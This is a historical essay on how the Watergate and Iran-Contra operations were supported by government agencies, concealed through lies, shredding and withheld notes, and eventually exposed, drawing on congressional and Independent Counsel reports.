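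Hunt soon wanted more, including a disguise for Liddy. CIA technicians met one or both men at least three times in a Washington safe house. The agency supplied two wigs, voice-altering devices, tinted glasses, a tape recorder and papers in the names of Edward Warren and George Leonard. It also lent them a camera hidden in a tobacco pouch and showed Liddy how to use it. In August, Hunt and Liddy took the camera and disguises to California to scout Fielding's building, which the Plumbers were about to burgle. The CIA developed their film, but the committee found that nobody at the agency knew why Hunt had taken the photographs.

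After the trip, Hunt asked for credit cards and a telephone number to back up his false address. The CIA refused both, along with a request for a secretary. Its staff were complaining about his demands, and on 27 August Cushman told Ehrlichman, who had arranged Hunt's access to the agency, that the help would have to end because Hunt had gone beyond the original agreement. The refusal came too late to affect the burglary a week later. Hunt and Liddy had already finished their scouting, and Barker's team used a crowbar and their own photographic equipment.

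The CIA also failed to ask for its equipment back, and Hunt returned only the camera. In March 1972 he wore the wig to a Denver hospital to question Dita Beard, a lobbyist for the company ITT. She had reportedly written a memo linking the settlement of an antitrust case to a gift for the Republican convention. That June he took the disguises and papers to the Watergate, where the police seized them. Recovering the equipment in 1971 would have prevented its later use, as the committee said, but the men who broke into the Watergate could have done so without disguises.

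Cushman was so accommodating partly because the CIA deferred to the White House. The agency's witnesses all said that they took requests from Nixon's top aides as orders from people speaking for the president. Cushman thought the CIA "was being ordered to assist" Hunt. James Schlesinger, a later director, told the committee that the agency gave the help with almost none of the approvals its rules normally required. Ehrlichman was trying to shift the blame, but he reasonably asked why the CIA had given Hunt "carte blanche for nearly a month".

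The committee also noticed that White House aides avoided the CIA's director, Richard Helms, and went to career military officers, whom they expected to comply without question. Helms might not have resisted much more than the officers did. When he learned of the arrangement afterwards, he treated it as settled, and he told the committee that the top man in the White House gets help when he asks for it.

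The CIA resisted more firmly after the Watergate arrests, when John Dean tried to get it to help the burglars. As late as February 1973, Dean asked Schlesinger whether the agency could retrieve the material on Hunt that it had given the Justice Department, and the agency did not do so. Hunt had already been convicted by then, so the purpose of Dean's request was clear.

### The profiles of Ellsberg

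The CIA had written psychological profiles of foreign leaders, and Hunt suggested that it write one of Ellsberg. David Young asked the agency for the profile in late July 1971. When Helms expressed reservations, Young assured him that the project had "the highest White House level support", and Helms agreed to it.

Unlike Cushman, the CIA's psychiatric staff knew exactly what they were being asked for, and they had good objections. Ellsberg was an American, so the work might fall outside the agency's mission. The staff also had too little information about him, and readers might mistake the result for the opinion of a doctor who had treated him.

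The psychiatrists' first profile, written from press articles and FBI documents, disappointed the Plumbers. On 12 August Young called a CIA medical representative to a meeting with Hunt and Liddy. According to a witness, Young said that Ehrlichman and Henry Kissinger had requested the study, that the president knew about it, and that it was one part of a "multi-faceted approach". The White House sent more biographical material. The psychiatrists replied that it added very little and tried to avoid writing a second version, but the Plumbers insisted.

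The CIA delivered the final profile on 12 November, after Helms had reviewed it. Hunt was one of the three men who received it, 11 weeks after Cushman had cut off the agency's technical help to him. Cushman had never heard of the profiles. The House Committee on Armed Services blamed the agency's habit of keeping its projects separate, which slowed the spread of news about Hunt. In October, other CIA staff were still dealing with him about an old French leak case.

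Compartmentalization can't explain why the CIA went ahead with the profile, though. Helms knew about both the profile and the help to Hunt, and the psychiatrists' objections reached him, but he gave in because Young invoked the White House.

### Missiles from the Pentagon

Secord could buy rifles in Portugal, but the missiles Iran wanted had to come from American stocks. Israel's shipments also depended on those stocks, because Israel expected the United States to replace the missiles it sent. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, had more power to stop the sales than anyone except Reagan because his department controlled the stocks. George Shultz, the secretary of state, also objected to the sales, but his department did not control any missiles.

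The Office of Independent Counsel found that when lawyers in Weinberger's department and the White House counsel's office learned of the 1985 shipments, they shared his view that the shipments were illegal. His objection had little practical effect that year because Israel was sending missiles it already owned. In 1986 he could have refused to release American missiles, but he ordered his department to supply them.

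By then Reagan had heard Weinberger's objection, overruled it and signed a finding with the attorney general's support. To resist further, Weinberger would have had to resign or refuse to carry out a direct presidential decision. Either would have forced Reagan to find another defense secretary and explain why. The missiles might still have gone to Iran, but Congress would probably have found out.

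The CIA's operations staff also gave in. They distrusted Manucher Ghorbanifar and had deep reservations about Secord, but their director, William Casey, wanted to use both men.

Officials who handled the details knew less. The Pentagon sold the missiles to the CIA under the Economy Act, and the CIA passed them to Secord. North described Secord to Casey and to General Colin Powell, Weinberger's military aide, as a purchasing agent for the CIA. His memo explaining the plan to Reagan called the go-between an "agent" three times and, according to the Independent Counsel, did not mention that Secord would keep most of Iran's money.

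At a briefing on 23 January 1986, North gave a Defense Department official and two CIA officials a false figure for what Secord would receive. He had also told CIA officials that the Pentagon's quoted price was too high, and the Pentagon later lowered it. The Economy Act governed only the Pentagon's sale to the CIA, which was meant to be at cost. The Pentagon received the price it had set and could not tell from that payment how much more Iran was paying.

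Reagan controlled the weapons until they reached Iran. After McFarlane's failed trip to Tehran, most of the HAWK parts stayed in Israel for about two months, until Reagan approved their delivery. No agency had similar control over the payments.

### Encryption devices from the NSA

The contra network had people in Washington, Miami, El Salvador and Costa Rica, and North did not want them using the CIA's communications. He said Casey and Poindexter had told him to find a secure alternative. He turned to the NSA, which gave him KL-43 encryption devices.

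The Iran-Contra Committees' report, *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), lists the six people who received the devices on 15 January 1986. Four were private citizens: Secord, Gadd, Quintero and William Langton, the president of Southern Air Transport. The other two were Colonel James Steele, who commanded the US Military Group in El Salvador, and Joseph Fernandez, the CIA's station chief in Costa Rica, whom the report calls by the alias Castillo. North kept another device in his office.

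It would have been normal for a White House officer to ask the NSA for such equipment, but much less normal to hand it to an airline president. The group also needed new key material every month, so there were regular chances to ask who was using the devices. North and Fernandez were still exchanging messages on them in June.

### The weapons drop of April 1986

The network's first successful delivery to contra units in southern Nicaragua used resources from three departments. The plane had come south under a State Department contract to carry humanitarian aid. Fernandez supplied the drop zone's location, and at his request CIA headquarters sent a flight path and an assessment of the danger from Nicaraguan forces. Steele told the crew how to avoid Nicaraguan radar and checked that the assault rifles were properly padded. The crew could not find the troops on 10 April but dropped more than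 20,000 pounds of weapons and supplies to them the next day.

The CIA had its own reasons for wanting this flight to succeed. The Independent Counsel's *United States v. Alan D. Fiers, Jr* says the agency had persuaded several commanders to leave Eden Pastora, a contra leader it considered ineffective and a security risk. CIA officers testified that Fernandez had authorised them to promise the commanders support. Fernando Chamorro, who was to lead the southern troops, said that a "Mr. Cliff" in Washington had promised him whatever weapons he thought necessary. Alan Fiers, who ran the CIA's Central American Task Force, used the cover name "Cliff Grubbs". Fiers maintained that he had offered only what the law allowed, with American weapons to follow once Congress restored military aid.

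Fiers first tried to get another contra group to send ammunition from its own stocks, but the group never sent any. On 20 March the House of Representatives rejected Reagan's request for $100 million. The commanders had been in southern Nicaragua for weeks without fresh ammunition, and the CIA had no lawful way to send them any. North's network, which depended on the CIA, had planes and weapons, so the CIA came to depend on it too.

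North wrote that Fiers had been briefed on the April drop and agreed with it. The Independent Counsel concluded that Fiers had encouraged and perhaps directed the mission. Fiers later told Congress that he "got a little too rambunctious". The Los Angeles Times' *Kept Silent on Contra Flights, CIA Figure Says* reported that he also said he had known CIA officers in Honduras and Costa Rica were helping the supply flights in ways that went "over the edge".

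The line between permitted and prohibited help was not always clear. From December 1985 the law let American officials advise the contras on delivering supplies but, according to a House report, not take part in "logistics activities integral to such operations". The Independent Counsel considered much of the flight information that Fiers gave the network legal because he had passed it on indirectly, but checking the padding on rifles before a weapons drop is much harder to classify as advice.

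In August 1985 Fernandez reported to CIA headquarters that Costa Rica's president, Luis Monge, would allow the airstrip, and asked for guidance. Fiers called Monge's interest "gratifying" but replied that the CIA could not be involved in pushing the project. Fernandez and the American ambassador, Lewis Tambs, went on using their official positions to win over senior Costa Ricans. Telephone records later showed more than 100 calls from Fernandez to North. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Former CIA Chief in Costa Rica Charged in Iran-Contra Probe*, prosecutors accused Fernandez of misleading a member of the task force about the airstrip's real purpose.

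By April or May 1986, Fiers knew that Fernandez was passing CIA intelligence straight to the supply network. Fiers helped draw up a plan to end this direct contact, but dropped it after colleagues called it too risky legally and politically. Headquarters had refused to sponsor the airstrip in writing, but left Fernandez in place while he was helping to build it.

Other people saw parts of the operation and assumed that someone had approved it. One CIA paramilitary officer picked drop sites for the network because he believed headquarters had authorised the work, though he knew the weapons came from private sources. General John Galvin, the head of US Southern Command, knew about the flights but testified that he thought private individuals were funding and running them. The Independent Counsel's *CIA Subject #1* concerns a senior field officer who did not know that CIA personnel under him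 were illegally supplying the contras.

Fiers also warned North when the CIA learned of the arms deals, so the agency's reports ended up protecting the dealers. When the agency heard in March 1985 that Secord was trying to buy weapons in China, Fiers told North. In April 1986 a source in Europe reported that Thomas Clines was arranging another shipment, and Fiers told North about that too. Clines later telephoned the source and angrily told him to stop talking. North testified that Casey and Clair George, who ran the CIA's operations, agreed to limit who saw such reports.

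### The officer who complained

A CIA officer, whom the Independent Counsel's report calls only CIA Officer #1, did object to what was happening at the Ilopango air base. In January 1986 CIA headquarters told staff in the region to record what the State Department's humanitarian flights carried and where they went. General Juan Bustillo, the Salvadoran air force commander, did not want the CIA reporting on the base and threatened to shut the operation down.

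Felix Rodriguez, a former CIA officer whom North had recruited, was also taking control of the humanitarian flights. Officer #1 asked headquarters who was in charge and waited two weeks for an answer. After one of the network's cargo planes crash-landed on a Salvadoran highway on 6 February, Officer #1 sent Fiers a cable headed "END THE SILENCE" that ended with the question "What is going on back there?"

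Fiers flew to Ilopango. He and Officer #1 found a transport plane being loaded for Honduras on Rodriguez's authority, although it was bigger than the Hondurans had agreed to accept. Fiers phoned North and persuaded him to cancel the flight. But according to Officer #1, Fiers also told the officer to expect more flights, which would carry weapons under North's management. Officer #1 urged Fiers to "get a handle on this", and Fiers replied that he would take care of North.

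On 5 February, the day before the crash, Edwin Corr, the American ambassador to El Salvador, had praised Officer #1's intelligence work but noted that he would prefer his "early promotion & transfer". After Fiers's visit, the CIA promoted Officer #1 to another post. Fiers later admitted that he had "probably" told the officer to leave Rodriguez out of his cables.

Officer #1 noticed that something was wrong, reported it promptly and kept asking about it. None of this worked, because his reports went to a man who already knew the answer and was helping North.

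### Refusals over money and aircraft

In February 1986 North had Richard Gadd charter a humanitarian aid flight from New Orleans to Ilopango. The plane then went on to a contra base, picked up ammunition and dropped it to the rebels. The State Department's humanitarian aid office caught this and refused to pay for that part of the trip. The refusal did not stop North from planning a similar flight in March, but this time he arranged for the Enterprise to pay for the weapons leg.

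The CIA's refusal to buy the network's aircraft was more effective. According to *The Enterprise and Its Finances*, North complained to Poindexter in July 1986 that the agency did not want to be "tainted" and would have to spend $8 million to $10 million replacing what he already had. Poindexter agreed to speak to Casey, but Fiers advised against the purchase.

Fiers later explained that he refused the planes because they were old and badly maintained and used too much fuel. He also did not want to "contaminate" the new $100 million programme with aircraft that people could trace to North. He had been willing to help the network while the CIA had no lawful way to arm the contras. Once Congress was about to fund the CIA's own programme, the planes threatened his budget, so his refusal is poor evidence that he had changed his mind about the law.

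It also mattered that Fiers knew who owned the planes. Around the same time, the CIA bought the *Erria*'s cargo of weapons from the same network because a chain of dealers had hidden the cargo's owner.

Hasenfus's plane was shot down in October, which ended any chance of a sale. Bustillo ordered the crews out of El Salvador, and his air force took over the warehouse at Ilopango. The crews flew the remaining planes to Honduras, where the Hondurans eventually kept them.

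## How the operations were hidden

While the operations were running, the people in them mostly tried to hide the White House's part, using aliases, middlemen and false shipping papers. After the police, the press or Sandinista soldiers uncovered something, senior officials tried to hide how much they themselves had known. These cover-ups relied on hush money, lies to investigators and document shredding, and they drew in people who had taken no part in the original operations.

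### Secrecy while the operations ran

To hide the White House's role, the Plumbers relied mainly on keeping its employees out of Fielding's office. At the Watergate a year later, the burglars gave the police false names. Angelo Lano, the FBI agent who led the investigation, recalled in the Grapevine, a magazine for former agents, that McCord called himself "Ed Martin". But the CIA had fingerprinted all five men before, so the FBI soon had their real names. Agents who searched their hotel rooms found an envelope with Hunt's name and address on it.

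McFarlane tried to keep the most sensitive matters off paper. When Saudi Arabia promised money for the contras in 1984, he told Reagan by putting a card in the president's daily briefing book. By his account, he added that nobody else knew, and Reagan replied, "Good, let's just make sure it stays that way." In 1985 he sent Michael Ledeen, a consultant to the NSC, to sound out Israeli officials about Iran, and he and Ledeen agreed to put nothing in writing.

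A consultant was also easy to disown. According to the Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. Robert C. McFarlane*, when Shultz learned of Ledeen's trip from the American ambassador in Israel and confronted McFarlane, McFarlane said Ledeen had gone on his own. McFarlane had used the same excuse a year earlier, after sending an NSC staff member, Howard Teicher, to ask Israel to help the contras.

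Officials later said that only a few people had known what North was doing because the work was compartmented, with each person told only what he needed to know. The Office of Independent Counsel found that this was often a pretence. At a meeting in the autumn of 1984, Casey asked North in front of Fiers whether he was helping the contras, and North said he was not. According to Fiers, Clair George told him afterwards that the exchange was a "charade" so that everyone present could deny knowing. When Casey complained to McFarlane that November about North's activities, McFarlane found it "very odd" because Casey already knew about them.

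Some of the ignorance was real. The Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. John M. Poindexter* records Poindexter's testimony that he kept the diversion from Reagan to give him "some deniability". If that is true, Reagan could honestly deny knowing about the diversion, but he also had no chance to forbid it.

Outside the government, North relied on private companies and false documents. An arms seller normally asks for an end-user certificate, in which a government promises that the weapons are for its own forces. Guatemala supplied false certificates covering nearly $8 million of munitions for the contras, made out to Energy Resources International, one of Secord and Hakim's companies. In late 1984 a Chinese official hesitated over a sale of anti-aircraft missiles because Guatemala was on bad terms with China, so North had to tell him that the certificates were false and the missiles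 were for the contras.

People in the Iran operation called the hostages "boxes," and Secord went by the name Copp, according to *Arms to Iran*, a chapter of the Iran-Contra Committees' report. The chapter also describes a lie North told in November 1985, when he needed the US embassy in Portugal to help get the HAWK missiles through. To hide his part in the operation, he told Robert Oakley, a State Department counter-terrorism official, that one of his people had discovered by accident that Israel was moving a shipment. North said this person had been buying arms for the contras, thereby admitting to an activity that Congress had banned.

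North also tried to steer reporters away. He encouraged John Singlaub, a retired general who openly raised money for the contras, to court publicity. Singlaub told the committees that he might be "the lightning rod" and draw attention away from the people on the covert side. In June 1985 North reported that Calero, at North's request, had warned a Miami Herald reporter that he would lose access to contra bases if he printed anything derogatory. According to the *Iran-Contra Affair*, the plan seems to have had some success, as Singlaub appeared in most of the major newspapers while the press did not mention Secord until mid-1986.

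Poindexter set up a message channel called "Private Blank Check" on the NSC's computer system. It let him and North write to each other directly, without going through the colleagues who could normally screen messages between staff. But the channel was still part of an official system, whose operators routinely made back-up tapes.

North was careless about putting details of his secret operation in writing. He filled notebooks, wrote candid computer messages and sent McFarlane long memos about weapons, money and battles. Some of the memos went into System IV, the NSC's permanent file for highly classified material, where clerks logged every document. Those memos became a problem as soon as Congress asked to see the file.

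### What Congress asked in 1985 and 1986

Casey misled the Senate Intelligence Committee in April 1985 by saying that the contras were getting weapons on their own and that the administration had "strictly honored" the limits on military aid. According to North, Casey had suggested using Secord to buy the weapons.

That summer, reporters got close to the truth. The Associated Press named North as the White House contact for private fundraising in June, and in August The New York Times reported that he had given the contras "direct military advice". Representative Michael Barnes, who chaired a House subcommittee on Latin America, wrote to McFarlane on 16 August to ask whether the NSC staff had helped to organise the rebels, influenced their military operations or put them in touch with donors. He also asked for every document about North's contacts with rebel leaders since October 1984. Four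 days later, Lee Hamilton, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, asked for a full report and the legal justification. Two senators and another representative sent questions that autumn, and Hamilton's committee questioned North in person a year later.

| Subject | What Congress heard | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Military advice | McFarlane, September 1985: the staff had given no tactical advice | North had reported in May that the contras attacked supply lines "in response to guidance" |
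| Money | McFarlane, September 1985: the staff had not solicited funds from Americans or foreign countries | McFarlane's appeal to the Saudi ambassador had led to $32 million in gifts |
| Supplies | McFarlane, October 1985: North had not helped to move supplies | North had put Secord in charge of buying and delivering weapons in June |
| North's contacts | North, August 1986: he had not been in touch with Singlaub for 20 months and was not often in touch with Robert Owen | Singlaub had helped him with fundraising and the press, and Owen carried cash and intelligence to the contras for him |

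McFarlane himself wrote the first letter, to Hamilton, on 5 September. He said he had "thoroughly examined the facts" and that there were no "parallel efforts" to support military activity in Nicaragua. North used the letter as a model for five more, which McFarlane signed. North later called the replies "erroneous, misleading, evasive, and wrong".

The examination of the facts had been designed to find little. Poindexter, then McFarlane's deputy, first assigned North to answer Barnes, and later testified that he wanted to withhold information. The officer who planned the document search proposed to keep it as narrow as Barnes's wording allowed. She excluded North's own office, saying it held only drafts and copies, but it held unlogged memos, his notebooks and letters to Calero and Owen. She left North to sample his own telephone logs. The committees found no evidence that she knew what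 she was missing, so she may have unknowingly made the concealment easier by trying to give Congress as little as possible.

Even this search turned up about 50 relevant documents. McFarlane picked out six memos that raised questions about compliance with the law and gave North a list of them. North taped the list to his desk. He rewrote one memo, changing "guidance" to "awareness" and cutting a passage about delivering lethal supplies. Paul Thompson, the NSC's lawyer, advised that both versions would have to go in the file with an explanation. McFarlane said he threw the altered version away.

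Barnes pressed for the documents. On 17 October McFarlane showed him a large stack of papers at the White House and said members of Congress could read them there but not take them away. Barnes asked him to send them to the House Intelligence Committee, which had secure storage, and McFarlane never replied. Hamilton accepted McFarlane's assurances and let the matter drop.

The newspaper reports were good and Barnes asked the right questions, but he had no easy way to check the answers. Reading the stack would probably have told him something, but not what was in North's office. Hamilton would have had to conclude that the national security adviser was lying directly to him about a programme the president cared about. The matter wasn't settled until a plane crashed 13 months later.

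McFarlane later called his answers "too categorical" but said he had not thought of them as lies. "You put your own interpretation on what the truth is," he testified at North's trial. He also claimed he had thought Congress was mainly interested in fundraising, which is hard to believe because he had Barnes's three questions in writing. On 10 August, just before the letters arrived, North had apologised to him for the bad press and offered to leave. McFarlane responded by approving a false passport for North's next trip to Central America.

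By the summer of 1986, new newspaper reports had led to a House resolution demanding information. Poindexter referred Congress back to McFarlane's letters and sent North to meet the House Intelligence Committee at the White House on 6 August. North admitted at his trial that he had lied at that meeting. The Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. Oliver L. North* quotes his explanation that he "felt like a pawn in a chess game being played by giants". He said he had promised foreign governments secrecy in the president's name, and that he knew lying was wrong but never thought it was unlawful.

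### The cover-up after the Watergate arrests

Hunt's office was the first threat to the operations' secrecy in June 1972. On 22 June Lano interviewed Charles Colson at the White House with John Dean, the president's counsel, sitting in. Colson mentioned that Hunt had an office next door. Dean, who had sent his deputy to empty it three days earlier, acted surprised and promised to help the FBI with the contents. On 26 June he gave agents two boxes of items from the office, including a pistol and a wig.

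Dean had kept back the most damaging papers, including State Department cables that Hunt had forged to blame John F. Kennedy for the 1963 murder of South Vietnam's president. Two days later, in Ehrlichman's office, Dean gave a set of these papers to L. Patrick Gray, the acting FBI director, who burned them that December. Dean later shredded two of Hunt's notebooks.

On 23 June Haldeman told Nixon that the FBI was "not under control" and that its agents had begun to trace the burglars' money, which would lead them from Barker's bank account to Nixon's campaign. The two men agreed to have the CIA tell Gray that the break-in was connected to secret CIA operations and that the FBI should back off. The White House taping system recorded the conversation, and the recording became known as the "smoking gun" tape when Nixon had to release it in August 1974.

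The story was plausible because all the burglars had CIA connections, and after a day and a half on the case Lano himself believed it was a botched CIA operation. He writes that Helms, the agency's director, refused to go along with the plan, but Helms's deputy, Vernon Walters, did warn Gray that afternoon that the inquiry might expose CIA activities in Mexico. Gray held up interviews with two men whose names were on the cheques. The delay lasted about two weeks, until Walters declined to put the claim in writing.

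On 3 July Gray summoned Lano and his superiors and waved a message complaining that headquarters was delaying interviews with senior White House and campaign officials. Lano said he had written it and it was true. Gray backed down and said he would urge Dean to bring the interviews forward. So the FBI was still arranging these interviews through Dean, who was managing the cover-up. Gray also kept Dean informed about the investigation.

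The burglars could have exposed the operation by talking, so Nixon's men paid them to keep quiet. Herbert Kalmbach, Nixon's personal lawyer, collected the first money, including about $75,000 in campaign cash from Maurice Stans. Anthony Ulasewicz, a retired New York policeman, delivered it under the name "Mr. Rivers", leaving some of it in airport lockers. Much of it went to Hunt's wife, Dorothy, who divided it among the defendants. Fred LaRue, a campaign official, took over in the autumn and used cash that Haldeman had kept at the White House. The payments totaled more than $400,000.

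Each payment also gave the recipients more to threaten the White House with. In March 1973 Hunt demanded about $120,000 more before he was sentenced. On 21 March Dean warned Nixon that buying the men's silence might cost a million dollars over two years, and Nixon said he could get the money. LaRue sent $75,000 to Hunt's lawyer that night. Much of the money went to legal fees and family expenses, as the payers claimed, but they had no innocent reason to hide it in lockers.

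Campaign officials also hid the purpose of Liddy's budget. Jeb Magruder, the campaign's deputy director, told investigators and the trial court that the money was for lawful intelligence work, such as infiltrating radical groups. Herbert Porter, another campaign official, supported his account. The false account lasted through the November election and the burglars' trial in January, in which nobody above Hunt and Liddy was convicted.

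When other means of concealment failed, the White House cited national security. In April 1973 Nixon used it as the reason for telling Henry Petersen, who headed the Justice Department's criminal division, to stay out of the Fielding burglary. That justification could not apply to the campaign's own burglary at the Watergate. When Archibald Cox became special prosecutor that May, the attorney general gave him sole responsibility for contesting claims of "national security" and executive privilege, according to the Watergate Special Prosecution Force.

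Cox subpoenaed tapes of nine of Nixon's conversations in July 1973. White House lawyers eventually said that the system had failed to record two of them. A third tape, of Nixon and Haldeman talking three days after the arrests, had 18½ minutes of buzzing where Haldeman's notes showed that they had discussed the break-in. Nixon's secretary, Rose Mary Woods, testified that she might have erased four or five minutes by leaving her foot on a pedal while she answered the telephone. But a panel of six experts concluded that someone had operated the machine's controls by hand at least five times. The tape had stayed in a vault until 28 September, two months after the subpoena, so whoever erased it almost certainly knew that prosecutors wanted it, but nobody was charged.

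### The false account of November 1986

The Iran-Contra cover-up began with the contra side of the operation. After Eugene Hasenfus's plane came down in October 1986, Clair George and Fiers lied to Congress about the government's part in the supply flights. Fiers said the aim was to "keep the spotlight off the White House". The *Iran-Contra Affair* reports that North gave false assurances to the Customs Service on 9 October, and that the service then narrowed its inquiry. North testified that he had started shredding in earnest early that month, after Casey told him the operation was unravelling and he should clean things up.

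The Iran sales became public in November. The biggest legal problem was the HAWK shipment of a year earlier, which had gone ahead without a finding. At White House meetings on 10 and 12 November, Poindexter left out Israel's sales in 1985. Most of the senior officials who heard his briefings that month had reason to know the briefings were wrong, but according to notes taken at the time, none of them corrected him.

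The NSC staff also drew up chronologies of the arms sales for officials to use with Congress. On 20 November North added the claim that the November 1985 cargo was supposed to be oil-drilling equipment. That afternoon Casey, Poindexter, Meese, North and three others met to review Casey's testimony for the next day. The CIA's draft said that the agency had been told the cargo was drilling equipment. North proposed the stronger claim that "no one in the U.S. Government" had known it was weapons, and the group accepted it.

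The new version lasted a few hours. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had seen a note from 18 November 1985 that contained the word "HAWKS" and in which Shultz's assistant recorded McFarlane telling Shultz about the shipment. Sofaer told Charles Cooper of the Justice Department that he would leave the government if Casey testified as planned. "We may all have to," Cooper replied. He called Meese, and they agreed to take the sentence out.

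North later testified that he, Poindexter, Casey and Thompson had all known his version was false, and that he assumed Meese, Cooper and Robert Gates of the CIA knew too. It is doubtful that Cooper knew, because that evening he was trying to find out which account was true, and at eight the next morning he went to CIA headquarters to make sure the sentence was gone.

The *Iran-Contra Affair* shows that removing it made little difference. On 21 November Poindexter told members of both intelligence committees that the United States had not learned of the HAWK shipment until January 1986. He promised the senators he would look into it. Casey then gave the literally true testimony that the flight crew had been told the cargo was oil-drilling parts. When Senator Patrick Leahy asked whether the CIA had known what was on the plane, Casey said it had not known until January. Leahy noticed that the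 NSC and the CIA were both claiming ignorance and asked whether someone was setting up "plausible deniability". Casey said he hadn't thought about it.

Within hours of promising to look into the facts, Poindexter tore up Reagan's retroactive finding of December 1985, which would have shown that both men knew about the missiles well before January. North said Poindexter destroyed it because it described a plain exchange of arms for hostages, and because revealing the American part in the shipment could endanger the hostages still in Lebanon. The danger may have been real, but it doesn't explain why Poindexter destroyed the document instead of leaving it locked in his safe.

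### Shredded papers and deleted messages

Meese began a fact-finding inquiry that same Friday, 21 November. When North heard about it, he went back for the six memos that had worried McFarlane in 1985. The clerk could find only five in the System IV file. North took those and wrote in changes to hide his help to the contras, and his secretary, Fawn Hall, typed new versions to replace the originals.

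Hall left the job unfinished because she stopped to help North shred documents. The Office of Independent Counsel's *Fawn Hall* records her estimate that she fed a foot and a half of paper into the shredder, in batches of 12 to 18 pages. NSC staff shredded papers every day, but she had never destroyed so many at once.

Reagan dismissed North on Tuesday, 25 November, and a security officer sealed North's offices. Hall realised that the original memos were still there. She hid about 16 pages in her boots and the back of her skirt and walked out with North and his lawyer, Thomas Green. She handed the papers to North in Green's car. By her account, Green asked what she would say about the shredding. She answered, "We shred every day," and he said, "Good." She had left some of the originals behind in her hurry, and investigators found both versions of the altered memos.

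Between 22 and 29 November, North deleted 736 messages from the White House computer system and Poindexter deleted 5,012. The Los Angeles Times' *Poindexter Erased 5,000 Computer Files, Jury Told* reports a computer manager's trial testimony that North deleted 732. On 24 November, Poindexter was logged on for 15 hours, starting at 4:30 a.m. Investigators later recovered most of the messages from back-up tapes, which neither man seems to have thought of.

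Meese made the NSC's documents easier to destroy. The Office of Independent Counsel notes that the Iran-Contra Committees criticised him for leaving them unprotected while he interviewed senior officials one at a time without taking notes. At a meeting on 24 November he told Reagan's advisers that the HAWK shipment might have been illegal but that the president had not known about it. Donald Regan, the chief of staff, knew that the claim about the president was false. He later said he did not want to be the one who broke the silence.

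### Why the cover-ups spread

Hiding an operation can take more people than carrying it out, because anyone an investigator might question has to cooperate. A handful of men knew about the Fielding burglary in advance. Hiding the White House's links to Watergate required help from the president's counsel, his personal lawyer Herbert Kalmbach, FBI head L. Patrick Gray, and campaign staff who had to explain the cash. Kalmbach and Gray had nothing to do with either burglary. North's secretary, Fawn Hall, had no say in his operations and knew few of the details, yet within a week she had altered and shredded records, smuggled others out of the building, and agreed with a colleague, Robert Earl, not to tell the FBI about the shredding.

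Each lie also had to agree with records and memories that the liars did not control. A note by Shultz's assistant contradicted Casey's testimony, and Walters refused to sign anything to support the CIA story in 1972. The planners then had to bring in another person or destroy another document, and anyone they recruited could become a witness. Dean, Magruder and Hall all later testified for the prosecution.

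Lying about a secret operation is also easier to prosecute than running one. To convict someone of running the contra supply network, a prosecutor had to show that the Boland Amendment covered the NSC staff, which the government's own lawyers disagreed about, and the amendment carried no criminal penalties. A false letter to Congress has a date, a signature and a definite claim that a jury can compare with the facts.

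Secrecy rules helped make the operations harder to prosecute than their concealment. The government refused to release classified information that North's defence was entitled to use, so prosecutors dropped the central conspiracy charges against him before his trial. They later narrowed the conspiracy charge against Poindexter to hiding the operations from Congress, partly because they would need fewer secret documents to prove it. In Watergate, the best evidence against Nixon also concerned the cover-up. No one has shown that he ordered the break-in, but he was recorded on tape planning to obstruct the FBI.

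The Watergate Special Prosecution Force also used charges of perjury or false statements as leverage, sometimes dropping them if the defendant pleaded guilty to the crime he had been hiding, as Krogh did.

Still, proving a statement false does not always prove a crime. The jury did not convict North over the 1985 letters, which McFarlane had signed. McFarlane told the jury, "I believe that I am at fault, not him."

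### Notes that stayed hidden until 1991 and 1992

Some officials withheld their notes, which concealed more for longer than the better-known shredding did. Early in 1987 Walsh's office asked the White House and every agency involved for all relevant records, including handwritten notes and diaries. The Office of Independent Counsel's *History of the Investigation* reports that some people produced their notes late or in part, and that others falsely said they had none. The CIA alternated between withholding documents and flooding investigators with them. Walsh's staff did not begin to see how much was missing until 1990.

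Charles Hill, Shultz's assistant, had taken nearly word-for-word notes of the secretary's meetings. Investigators did not get the most revealing notes until 1990 and 1991. The notes showed that Shultz had known about the planned missile shipments of 1985 and their delivery, though he had testified that he did not know the details. The Office of Independent Counsel concluded that Hill had withheld information and that parts of Shultz's testimony were incorrect, "if not false". Shultz accepted that the notes were accurate and said he would have testified differently if he had had them. Walsh did not charge him, because he could not prove that Shultz had lied.

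Weinberger's notes led to his indictment in June 1992. The Office of Independent Counsel's *Officers of the Department of Defense* says that Weinberger regularly received secret intelligence reports on the negotiations with Iran from September 1985. Regan's notes, which he handed over in 1992, recorded the November 1986 meetings at which Poindexter and Meese gave their false accounts. Vice President George Bush also kept a diary. Investigators asked for such material in 1987 but did not learn of the diary until December 1992, when Bush was president and about to leave office.

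Withholding notes worked better than destroying documents. Shredding is conspicuous, and a deleted message may survive on a back-up tape, but nobody else knew for certain what was in a cabinet secretary's private notes. The men who held the notes were also witnesses at first, not suspects, so investigators had little reason to search their papers. Congress finished its hearings in the summer of 1987 without the notes.

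By the time Walsh had them, the five-year limit on bringing charges had passed for most of what had been said in November 1986, and witnesses could plausibly say they had forgotten. The Office of Independent Counsel's *Conduct of CIA Officials in November 1986* describes another effect of the delay. Walsh decided against further indictments at the agency mainly because three key witnesses were unavailable. The most important was Casey, who had died in 1987.

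Some of the concealment was permanent. Nobody has recovered the missing 18½ minutes of Nixon's tape or the papers North shredded. The Independent Counsel thought that North had destroyed any documents that could have shown whether Reagan knew about the diversion. That left only Poindexter's word that he had never told Reagan.

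## How the operations were exposed

Early warnings based on good evidence did not stop the Iran-Contra operations. Newspapers named North 16 months before his network lost a plane, and a CIA officer worked out the diversion three months before the attorney general announced it. The lost plane, a report in a Lebanese magazine and a memo that North failed to shred did far more to expose the operations, just as a strip of tape on a door had exposed the Watergate break-in in 1972.

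### Newspaper reports on North

Some of the early stories came from people who had fallen out with the contras. Two weeks after the Associated Press named North in June 1985, the Miami Herald quoted Edgar Chamorro, whom the main contra group had pushed out of its leadership. According to the *Iran-Contra Affair*, Chamorro said that North and a CIA officer had visited a rebel base in spring 1984 and promised that the White House would "find a way" to keep the movement alive. By mid-August most major American news organisations had reported on North. Reagan answered that "we're not violating any laws" as he signed that summer's humanitarian aid into law.

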